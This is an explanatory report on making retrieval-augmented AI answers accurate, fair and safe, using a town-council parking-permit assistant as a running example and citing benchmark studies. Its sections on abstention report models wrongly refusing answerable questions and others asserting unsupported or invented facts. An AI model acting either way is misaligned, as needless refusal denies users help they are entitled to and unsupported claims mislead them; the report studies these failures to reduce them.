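# Making retrieval-augmented AI answers accurate, fair and safe

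## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what do accuracy, fairness and safety require of it?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building AI assistants in which software first searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, then writes an answer from the results. Businesses use RAG to let staff query internal files, and public bodies use it to answer questions from the content of their own websites. Part of the appeal is easier upkeep, since an operator can change the knowledge the system draws on without retraining the model, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *retrieval-augmented generation*.

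Retrieval does not guarantee a good answer. The search can miss the page that matters, the page can be out of date, and the model can add claims that aren't on any page. An operator who has promised to use AI "responsibly" therefore needs to know what that promise requires of a retrieval-augmented system and which parts of the system must meet each requirement.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a town council has an assistant on its website, and a resident types, "I'm moving out in March. Can I get money back on my parking permit?"

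Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The council's web pages and leaflets form the corpus, the collection that the system can search. Software cuts each document into passages, often a paragraph or two long, and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Where the software cuts matters, because if the refund rule is in one passage and the sentence excluding visitors' permits is in the next, the search may find the rule without the exception.

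When the question arrives, a component called the retriever turns it into an embedding too and compares it with the embedding of every passage. A common score is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The retriever then passes on the few highest-scoring passages. Here they might be the council's page on permit refunds, a notice about parking zones and some advice on council tax for people moving house, which is no use to this resident but shares many words with the question.

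The software then pastes the passages into a prompt, the text that the model receives, together with the question and a standing instruction such as "answer only from these passages and link to the ones you use". The model writes:

"Yes. The council refunds each full month left on your permit, minus a £10 charge. There is no paper permit to return, and the money arrives within five working days."

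A link to the refund page follows. In symbols, the whole step is

r = G(instruction, documents, question)

where r is the response and G is the language model. "Documents" here means only the handful of passages that the retriever picked. If the system passes on five passages and the right one ranks sixth, the model works as though that passage did not exist. G also brings along whatever the model absorbed in training, which the operator did not choose and cannot easily inspect. That is how an answer can contain a sentence with no basis in any of the documents.

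Many current systems are more elaborate. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe add-ons that rewrite a vague question before the search or reorder the passages after it. They also describe "agentic" versions, in which the model plans its own searches, reads the results and searches again. The formula still holds for the final answer, but the documents in it now depend on the model's earlier choices, so an early mistake can affect the result.

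### Why people expected fewer invented facts

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the design under its present name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that when a model holds all its knowledge in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, people cannot easily correct or extend that knowledge or see where an answer came from, and the model sometimes makes things up. Their design adds a store of documents that people can read and edit.

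The team joined a retriever to BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, and gave it Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. They trained the retriever's question encoder and the model together. In one version, the probability of an answer y to a question x was

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top few passages z. The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, and the second is how likely the model is to write that answer with the passage in front of it. An answer does well if it is likely given the passages that the retriever ranks highly. Today's systems often skip the joint training and simply put the passages in the prompt of a ready-made model.

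The RAG system performed well for its time. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model working without documents. In another test, the models wrote clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and human evaluators compared 452 pairs, each with one clue from the RAG system and one from BART alone. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the BART clue more factual in 7.1%. This gap explains much of the early hope that retrieval would eliminate hallucination, meaning statements that a model presents as fact without support in its sources. The judgments were only relative, though, and in 17.7% of pairs the evaluators found neither clue good.

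In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia, 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. The results are evidence that operators can update a system by swapping its documents, as the team argued, and also that stale documents produce wrong answers almost every time when the facts have changed. The team also warned that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, "will probably never be entirely factual and completely devoid of bias".

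### Turning principles into tests

Governments and standards bodies have written many lists of principles for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental set in 2019. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now endorse the principles, and a 2024 update put more weight on safety, privacy and the integrity of information. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, ties responsible practice to keeping decisions about a system in line with its intended aim and values, which is hard to dispute but too general to test.

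The framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), is more concrete. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable, which includes accuracy
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The text is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" for super intelligence). But the 2023 definitions of accuracy and safety come from an international technical standard, so they do not depend on the revision.

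Researchers who apply such lists to RAG differ slightly on the headings. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, start from NIST's work and give safety its own heading, while Zhou and colleagues use six headings that don't include safety. Accuracy, fairness and safety are easier to test than the rest because they show up in the answer itself, so a tester can ask questions and grade the answers. Privacy and accountability depend more on how the operator handles data and keeps records.

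The standard that NIST quotes defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". For a written answer, a tester splits the text into claims, which are single factual statements, and works out what share of them is true. The tester also lists the facts that a full answer must contain and counts how many are there. Suppose the council's refund page also says that residents must apply within 30 days of moving. If the assistant leaves out this deadline, a resident who relies on its answer could lose the money, even though every claim in the answer is true. The second count also exposes an assistant that never answers anything and so makes no false claims. NIST wants test sets to represent the conditions of expected use, which here means questions in residents' own words, typing errors included, rather than questions that staff wrote with the refund page open.

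Fairness is harder to define because, as NIST notes, perceptions of it differ between cultures and applications. A workable requirement is that answers should not differ between groups of people without a reason relevant to the question. To check this, a tester asks the same question many times, changing only a detail such as the resident's name or the language, and compares how accurate and complete the answers are and how often the assistant declines to answer. If accuracy for group g is A(g), the gap to explain is the highest A(g) minus the lowest. A driver with a disabled person's permit should get a different answer if a different refund rule applies, but there is no good reason to tell people who write in Polish about the refund and not the deadline. The requirement also covers how answers describe groups. Ni and colleagues note that bias can enter both when the system selects passages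 and when the model writes the answer. Whether retrieval makes unfair answers more common has to be tested by experiment. Equal scores do not guarantee fairness, and NIST gives the example of a system with balanced results that people with disabilities still cannot use.

Under the standard, a system is safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The requirement most specific to an assistant is that it give no harmful help, such as instructions for forging a disabled person's permit. Testers write requests that the assistant should refuse and count how many it fulfils. They also need harmless requests that look similar, such as "How do I report a forged permit?", and a count of how many the assistant refuses, which are false positives. NIST's definition covers more than harmful help, and it overlaps with accuracy. A wrong refund charge is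 a nuisance, but a wrong dose of medicine in a health service's answer is a safety failure even though nobody asked for anything harmful.

These demands conflict. For example, blocking every question that contains the word "forged" reduces unsafe answers but also blocks more harmless questions. NIST observes that measurement can show how large such a trade-off is, but not how to resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and people have to set the thresholds.

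### Supported is not the same as true

Testing claims against the facts is slow, because somebody has to know the facts. Testing them against the retrieved passages is much quicker, since the passages are already there and software can do the comparing (a support check). Operators therefore have good reason to measure groundedness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. It is a useful number, and it is easy to mistake for accuracy. The assistant's answer about the parking permit contains four claims, and they come apart like this:

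| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "The council refunds each full month left." The refund page contains the rule, and the rule is in force. | "Minus a £10 charge." The page gives £10, but the council raised the charge to £15 in April and nobody updated the page. |
| **Unsupported** | "There is no paper permit to return." No retrieved passage covers this. The council happens to have gone paperless. | "The money arrives within five working days." No retrieved passage gives a time, and payment takes about six weeks. |

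Two of the four claims have support, so groundedness is 50%. Two are true, so accuracy is also 50%, but only the claim about full months is both supported and true. If the council added a perfect support check that deleted every unsupported claim, the claims about the paper permit and the five working days would be removed. Groundedness would rise to 100%, but accuracy would stay at 50%, and the resident would lose a true and useful sentence.

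Similarly, the definition of hallucination does not depend on whether a statement is true. The sentence about the paper permit is a hallucination even though it is correct, while the £10 charge is wrong but not a hallucination.

Correct answers without a source also occur in tests of real systems. On Natural Questions cases where no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still got 11.8% right. A system that can only copy its answer from a passage would have scored zero. The passages may have held clues to some of those answers, but others probably came from the model's training. It is debatable whether an operator should welcome such answers, because the user can't tell a correct one from a lucky guess.

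What a model learned in training can also contradict the retrieved passages. Zhou and colleagues put this first among the difficulties that retrieval creates for factual answers. If the training data included a news story about the new £15 charge, the model has two figures to choose from. If it is instructed to use only the passages, it should answer £10. That instruction works well when the page is newer than the training data, and badly when it is older.

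### Where an operator can intervene

Each input to G is a place to exert control, and so are the steps before and after it:

- Corpus: choose which documents go in, and remove or correct those that have gone out of date.
- Retrieval: change how the system ranks passages and how many it passes on.
- Prompt: tell the model to stick to the passages, link to them and decline when they do not contain the answer.
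- Generation: choose or train a model that reliably follows such instructions.
- Check before display: test the draft for support, for harm (with a safety filter) and for breaches of the operator's own rules, then show, repair or withhold it.
- Monitoring: keep testing the live service, have people review a sample of real answers, and be ready to switch it off.

Ni and colleagues warn that mistakes at one stage can compound at the next and become hard to trace. This makes an operator's choice of control important. Retrieval limits how well much of the rest of the system can work. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their trained retriever with one that matches words, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference on a development set of Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On a separate fact-checking task, the top ten results included an article that human annotators had marked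 as evidence 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, even a model that followed its retrieved sources perfectly would have lacked that article.

The two false claims about the parking permit need different fixes. A stricter prompt or a support check could remove the claim about five working days. Neither would correct the £10 charge, because the page itself is out of date. The retriever finds the right page, the model copies the figure from it, and the support check passes because the figure is there. NIST advises that managing risk may take human intervention where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. Here, someone at the council who knows that the charge went up in April needs to correct the page.

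## How is an answer tied to its sources, and when should the system decline to answer?

The council's outdated £10 charge is easiest to fix in the corpus, before any resident asks about it. If staff delete superseded pages and record a date and a responsible person for each page they keep, the retriever cannot pick up last year's leaflet, and someone knows to change the figure in April. But a resident who moved out in February may need the old charge. If staff instead keep the old page and date it, the system can find either charge. The system in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) can restrict a search to documents published up to a given day. However, a date may show only when somebody last saved a page, and the council's page could carry yesterday's date because someone corrected a spelling mistake.

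### Splitting pages and ranking passages

Cutting a page into passages can remove words that readers need to understand a passage. Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, had two experts rate how relevant passages from climate laws and policies were to a set of questions. Sometimes the experts could not tell because the passage lacked context. For example, a passage might start with "the minister is responsible for" and never name the minister. To judge a passage for a question about Tajikistan's plans, the experts needed to know whether Tajikistan had published the document.

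A simple remedy is to copy the document's title, date and section heading into every passage before the software computes the embedding. A sentence about visitors' permits is more likely to be retrieved alongside the refund rule if it carries the label "Parking permit refunds: exceptions". The retriever can still miss it, because it remains a separate passage. Longer passages would keep the rule and the exception together, but they also bring in more irrelevant text.

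Many systems then rerank, which means that a second program rescores the passages that the search returned. An operator can use this step to favour recent documents. The formula in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* is

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age / h)

where α is 0.7 by default and h, the age at which the recency bonus halves, is 14 days. Suppose the council's refund page has a similarity of 0.8 to the resident's question and is 60 days old, while a notice about parking zones has a similarity of 0.5 and went up today. The refund page scores 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. The notice scores 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 and wins, although it is no use to the resident. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns of this problem in general terms: sorting by recency can sacrifice relevance.

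Multiplying the two factors would be safer here. With the yearly scale in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), a 60-day-old document keeps 98% of its relevance score, so the refund page still ranks first. A two-week half-life is far too short for charges that change once a year, though it may suit news.

An operator can weight authority in the same way, so that the council's own page ranks above a residents' newsletter. This helps when a poor source contradicts a good one. In the parking case, however, the official page is out of date, so the extra weight would move the £10 charge further up the list.

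### Why "use only these documents" does not bind the model

A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is, given all the text in its prompt. It does this with its parameters, which hold everything it learned in training. Adding the instruction "answer only from these passages" to the prompt makes some continuations less likely, but it can't stop the model from using its parameters. Without them, the model couldn't read English or work out that "money back" means a refund. The facts it learned in training aren't stored separately from these abilities.

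The grounding instruction can still have a large effect. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models received questions with the note "No facts are available" in place of documents. Their F1 score (overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1) was 0.299 under a permissive prompt and 0.035 under a strict one, so the strict instruction suppressed most of what they could recall.

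A system can easily decline when retrieval finds nothing, but a working retriever usually returns its best matches even when none of them contains the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 small and mid-sized models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Each model still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions with insufficient documents. The models also declined up to 29.7% of another 300 questions whose documents did contain the answer. Phi-4, which answered least often when the documents were insufficient, wrongly declined 18.3% of the answerable questions.

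Passages that are true but about the wrong thing are a particular problem. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions written for the study, each with an "insufficient information" option. Among questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, adding a true passage about a different year, place or entity made the model switch to the wrong answer suggested by the passage 29.3% of the time. For the council, an example would be last year's charges under a clear heading with last year's date.

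The team then told the models to use only passages that applied to the question, and otherwise to abstain. The share of misled answers fell to 15.1%, while abstention rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. Abstaining was the right response under that instruction, so most of this change was an improvement. But when the models had only the right passage, the instruction reduced correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3%. Larger models and models that reason before they answer may do better, but the team didn't test either.

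Even a correct answer may come from the model's training rather than the documents. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests checking this by asking the question with and without the documents. If the answers are identical, the model may not be using the documents.

### Citations for each claim

An operator can go further and require a link after every claim. Software can then reject any sentence without one, and a resident can click through and read the rule. No page supports the sentence "There is no paper permit to return", so the model has to drop it or attach a link that does not support it. False citations are the method's main weakness, because they look just like good ones until somebody opens the link or a support check compares the claim with the linked page.

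*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tax assistant that cites its sources and declines to answer when the best passage's similarity score falls below a set threshold. This rule is fast and easy to explain, and it should catch questions on subjects the corpus doesn't cover. It works much less well when a passage is on the right subject but lacks the fact the user wants, because such a passage can still score highly.

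Developers can also train a model to cite by showing it many answers with correct links and adjusting its parameters to make such answers more likely. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) describe a related method called Self-RAG, which trains a model to judge whether a passage fully or only partly supports what it has written. They note that such methods can detect partial support but don't identify what is missing. Training also ties the behaviour to one model, so the developer has to repeat the work at every model update, and later training for other purposes can weaken the behaviour. Chen and colleagues list these problems for models trained to abstain, and the same problems apply to citing.

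### Relevant but insufficient

If relevance is too weak a condition for answering, an operator needs a stronger one. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. The necessary facts may be spread over several passages, but the reader must not have to guess how they connect. Text that is inconclusive or contradicts itself is insufficient.

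*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that traces the number to Room 404 at CERN is sufficient to answer the question, but one that explains only that the server cannot find the page is not, even though it is highly relevant.

The definition does not require the text to be true, so software can apply it without having the right answer. The council's outdated page therefore counts as sufficient context for a question about the refund charge, and a sufficiency check would let the answer "£10" through.

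To find a way to label cases in bulk, the team compared several automatic methods with human judgments of 115 pairs of questions and texts. A prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human judgments 93% of the time. The team then used it to sort 452 questions from one standard test set and 500 from each of two others, and graded the models' responses as correct, wrong or abstaining. In Musique, one of the three sets, 55.4% of the questions lacked sufficient context, even though the team had used only questions its makers had labelled answerable.

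Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is desirable, since a model should answer when the documents contain the answer. But the models also answered when the documents were insufficient. A relevant but incomplete document can lead a smaller model like Gemma to give more wrong answers than it would with no document. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones.

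The models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the context was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. For others, the documents contained part of the answer and the model had learned the rest in training. An operator who requires answers to be supported by the documents will want to discard these anyway, but one who mainly cares about accuracy would lose many correct answers if the system declined whenever the context was insufficient.

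### What newer models do

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024. The most informative recent test is *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which uses the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on March 31, 2025. It has 700 questions that the wiki could answer and 300 about features that only appeared in pages created later. One of the 300 is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the saved wiki doesn't include it, so a model should say that the information is missing. Gemma 4 31B did so, adding that its documents listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor is not a recognized item and "would provide 0 armor points".

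The team tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. They counted a response as a correct abstention only if it acknowledged the gap without denying that the item exists.

| | No retrieval | One search | Up to two further searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

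Retrieval helped on both counts, but letting the model search again undid some of the benefit and barely improved accuracy. With more material to read, a model is more likely to find something that looks like an answer. GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but then it searched further, found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how well it abstained, so an operator can't count on a larger or newer model to solve the problem.

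Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search had the opposite effect. Across nine models, it raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. The type of question probably explains the difference. Theirs included "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", which a model can recognise as faulty before it reads anything, so search results mostly add distraction. The Minecraft questions look ordinary, and a model can tell that the answer is missing only by checking the documents. Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more when the search results indicated that the question had no answer. Questions to a council are probably more like the Minecraft ones, but that is a guess until someone tests it on the council's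 own logs.

Rayeed and colleagues found that passages can also mislead a model by answering too generally. For example, a model asked which disease lovastatin treats may read that it treats hyperlipidemia when the expected answer is a specific form, familial hyperlipidemia. On 856 such questions about drugs, abstention was 13.8 points lower when passages named only the broader disease family than when they named neither the family nor the specific disease. About half of the extra answers were wrong. To check the cause, the researchers edited pages that did name the specific disease. Abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the disease's name with the family name than when they deleted the sentence. Neither a larger model nor an instruction to abstain when a page named only a broad category solved the problem.

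Training a model to abstain helps it decline unanswerable questions, but can also make it decline questions it could have answered. In the Minecraft test, Trust-Align 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with such training, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the version without it. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off across models. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable ones.

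*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) reports a better trade-off from training a model on matched versions of each question, with and without supporting documents. The model learned to abstain when the search had found no supporting documents, with no measurable loss on supported questions. The hard cases, in which passages are only partly relevant, remain an open problem for this method.

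A separate check can judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model writes anything, which avoids retraining the model. Chen and colleagues built one from three small components. They test whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the whole set as sufficient. Given one sufficient and one insufficient case built from the same example, the check ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model and 50% for chance. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. Because it still gets roughly one pair in six wrong, it makes more sense to use the check as one input to the decision than to rely on it alone.

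### Trading coverage for fewer errors

Most of these signals are scores rather than verdicts, and the operator has to choose a cut-off. Let s be a score for how likely an answer is to be correct, and let the system answer only if s ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Then

coverage(t) = questions answered / all questions

error rate(t) = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose the council tries out its assistant on 1,000 questions and grades every draft answer. The numbers are invented:

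| Threshold t | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer everything) | 1,000 | 725 | 275 | 100% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 645 | 155 | 80% | 19.4% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 525 | 75 | 60% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 300 | 285 | 15 | 30% | 5.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 stops 120 wrong answers and withholds 80 correct ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 stops only 60 wrong answers and withholds 240 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. If the harm is k times as great, the system should answer when the chance of being correct is at least k / (k + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 9. A council might accept a threshold of 0.5 for questions about opening hours but want 0.9 for questions about eviction notices.

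The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. Models' confidence estimates are often poor. Joren and colleagues combined such estimates with the sufficiency label in a simple statistical model that predicts errors. At a given coverage (the share of questions answered), this improved Gemma's accuracy on answered questions by more than 10% on one dataset, at the coverage levels where it helped most. It did not improve accuracy on another dataset, where Gemma was wrong most of the time.

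Accuracy can rise sharply when a system declines to answer some questions. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports 52.6% accuracy when a system answered every question in a deliberately biased test set, 62.0% when it answered 80% of them and 78.0% when it answered half. Per 100 questions, going from answering all of them to answering 80 removes 17 wrong answers and 3 correct ones. When the system answers only half the questions, more than one in five of its answers is still wrong.

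There is also a floor that no score can beat. If a system is wrong on a share μ of all questions and the operator wants an error rate of at most α among those answered, the system must decline at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all questions, because even a perfect score can only remove the wrong answers one at a time. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a general version of this bound. For the council, with μ = 27.5% and α = 5%, it comes to 23.7%. The assistant in the table declines 70% to reach the same error rate. The difference is the price of an imperfect score, and better scoring could recover some of it. Getting below 23.7% requires better answers in the first place, which usually means better documents or better retrieval.

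### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gave 5% errors in a trial may give more in service, partly by bad luck in the choice of trial questions. Conformal methods allow for this. The operator grades the system's answers to n calibration questions and counts, for each possible threshold, how many wrong answers the system would have given. Conformal risk control, which *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses to decide when a reasoning model should abstain, then picks the lowest threshold for which

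(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator covers the worst case for the next question. The probability that the system answers that question wrongly is guaranteed to be at most α.

With the council's numbers and α = 8%, a threshold of 0.5 fails because 156 / 1,001 is 15.6%, while a threshold of 0.7 passes at 7.6%. The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. Residents see only the answers the system gives, and the table shows that 12.5% of those are wrong at 0.7. Operators who quote a guaranteed error rate should state whether it is a share of all questions or only of those answered.

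*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes newer methods that aim to limit the error rate among answered questions. They rewrite the condition "wrong answers divided by answers is at most α" as "wrong answers minus α times answers is at most zero", which involves simple averages and is easier to control.

All of this assumes that the calibration questions and the next real question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The assumption fails if staff wrote the calibration questions and residents write the real ones, if the council changes its charges in April, or if a storm brings hundreds of questions about fallen trees that nobody asked during calibration. The operator then has to collect new questions and calibrate again.

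Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over everyone. A system can meet an 8% limit overall and still give wrong answers to 20% of the people who write in Polish, so a fairness test would need a separate count for each group. The guarantee also covers only what the graders checked. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) notes that existing methods take the labels of right and wrong as given. If the council's graders compare answers with the refund page instead of the current price list, they will mark "£10" as correct, and the guarantee will be calculated from that mistake.

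### Alternatives to silence

Often the system doesn't need to decline, because it can search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions after surgery. The first search finds the medications and the diet. A sufficiency check identifies the missing part, and the system searches specifically for rashes and adverse events. Google reports 90.1% accuracy on 824 multi-step questions. All of those questions have answers, so the result does not contradict the Minecraft finding that repeated searching makes models worse at declining when the answer isn't there.

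If the second search also fails, the system can give a partial answer that lists the medications and the diet and states that the records it searched contain nothing about allergic reactions. Saying "The patient had no allergic reactions" would repeat the copper horse armor mistake and put the patient at risk, because failing to find a record of a reaction doesn't show that none occurred.

The system can also give a partial answer by being less specific. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method called conformal factuality, which arranges possible claims from specific to general and selects the most specific one that meets a correctness guarantee. For the drug question, "lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia" is useful, and the passage supports it. The council's assistant could tell the resident that a charge applies and link to the current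 price list.

When a question is unclear, the system can ask the user what they mean. For example, "Can I get money back on my permit?" has one answer for residents' permits and another for visitors' permits. Models rarely ask on their own. Xie and colleagues tested models on underspecified questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" and counted asking for clarification as a correct response. The models with search handled only 22.0% of these questions correctly. If a question has just two readings and the documents cover both, the system can save the user a step by answering both.

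Partial answers are harder to grade than plain ones. *MARO* (2026) has a separate category for hedged replies, in which a model declines to answer and then answers anyway. A grader who stops reading at "the documents do not give a processing time" would record an abstention, even if the next sentence states that the money will arrive within five working days.

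## How can a system check that its sources support an answer?

The council's assistant told the resident that the money would arrive within five working days, although no retrieved passage gave a time. A support check is meant to catch claims like this before anyone reads them. Software splits the draft answer into claims, looks for evidence for each one, scores how well the evidence supports it and compares the score with a threshold. The system then has to deal with any claims that score below the threshold.

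### From a draft answer to a verdict on each claim

A system needs to check each claim separately, because a source may support only part of a sentence. For example, a page could support the refund in "The council refunds each full month left on your permit, minus a £10 charge" but not the charge, or the reverse. Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so "it arrives within five working days" becomes "the refund arrives within five working days". *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split answers into claims, one sentence at a time. The model has to keep negations, amounts, dates and words like "may", since losing one can change what needs checking. It never receives the retrieved documents, because it might then reword a claim to fit the evidence.

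Evidence is easy to find in three short passages, since the checker can process all of them for every claim. With long documents, a checker that processes everything at once can miss a single contradicting sentence. The RT4CHART system therefore splits the retrieved text into windows of 25 sentences that overlap by 10, and checks each claim against each window and then against the full text.

The second pass handles claims whose evidence is scattered. In one example, with windows of only two sentences, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence in the source limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives the seven days. No window holds all three, so the claim is supported only in the second pass. Another claim, that the trial includes priority email support,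 fails both passes because the source doesn't mention it. On one test set, the second pass raised the share of faulty answers the system caught from 65.5% to 71.8%. On a larger one, the system caught more faulty answers with the second pass but also flagged more sound ones, for no net gain.

To turn evidence into a score, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask a language model whether the source supports the claim. They then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the replies "Yes" and "No":

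support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the claim passes a threshold of 0.5. The score is not calibrated, so it is not a true probability.

Some checkers report whether the documents support a claim, contradict it or do not cover it, instead of giving only a pass or fail. The system can use the documents to correct a claim they contradict, for example by changing a charge of £12 to the £10 given on the page, but not a claim they do not cover, such as a processing time that no page gives.

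RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim fails, which is a strict rule for long answers. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag about 37% of fully supported nine-claim answers (1 − 0.95⁹).

### Scoring the answer and its links

Once every claim has a verdict, software can calculate groundedness by dividing the number of supported claims by the total. That figure does not show whether the links in an answer lead to the right place. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) defines two measures for that:

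citation recall = statements that their linked passages fully support / all statements

citation precision = links that contribute to that support / all links

A link between a statement and a passage counts towards precision only if the link is relevant and all the passages linked to the statement together fully support it. A link is irrelevant if its passage cannot support the statement alone and the other linked passages would still support it without that passage.

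Here is the council's answer again, this time with links. Passage 1 is the refund page and passage 2 is the notice about parking zones.

| Claim | Linked passages | Support in any retrieved passage? | Support in the linked passages? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council refunds each full month left | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The council deducts £10 | 2 | Yes, in passage 1 | No | 0 of 1 |
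| There is no paper permit to return | None | No | No | None |
| The money arrives within five working days | None | No | No | None |

Groundedness is still 50%. Citation recall is 1/4, or 25%, and citation precision is 1/3, or 33%. If the model had linked the £10 charge to the refund page, recall would have been 50% and precision 67%, but groundedness would not have changed.

Operators need to measure both citation recall and citation precision. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), which uses human judges for a similar pair of measures, notes that an answer could get high recall by citing every page on the internet for every statement. Such an answer would have very low precision.

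A set of links can score well on both measures and still be useless. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five links on the words "novel" and "the choice", which only repeat what the user already knew, and none on "three months", which is what the user asked for.

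### A test set with human labels

Measuring how well a checker works requires answers that people have already checked. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides 17,790 of them. Six language models from 2023 wrote the answers by responding to everyday questions using three web passages each, describing restaurants and bars from Yelp data, or summarising news articles. Two annotators independently marked the hallucinated words in each answer, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and 78.8% on which words were hallucinated.

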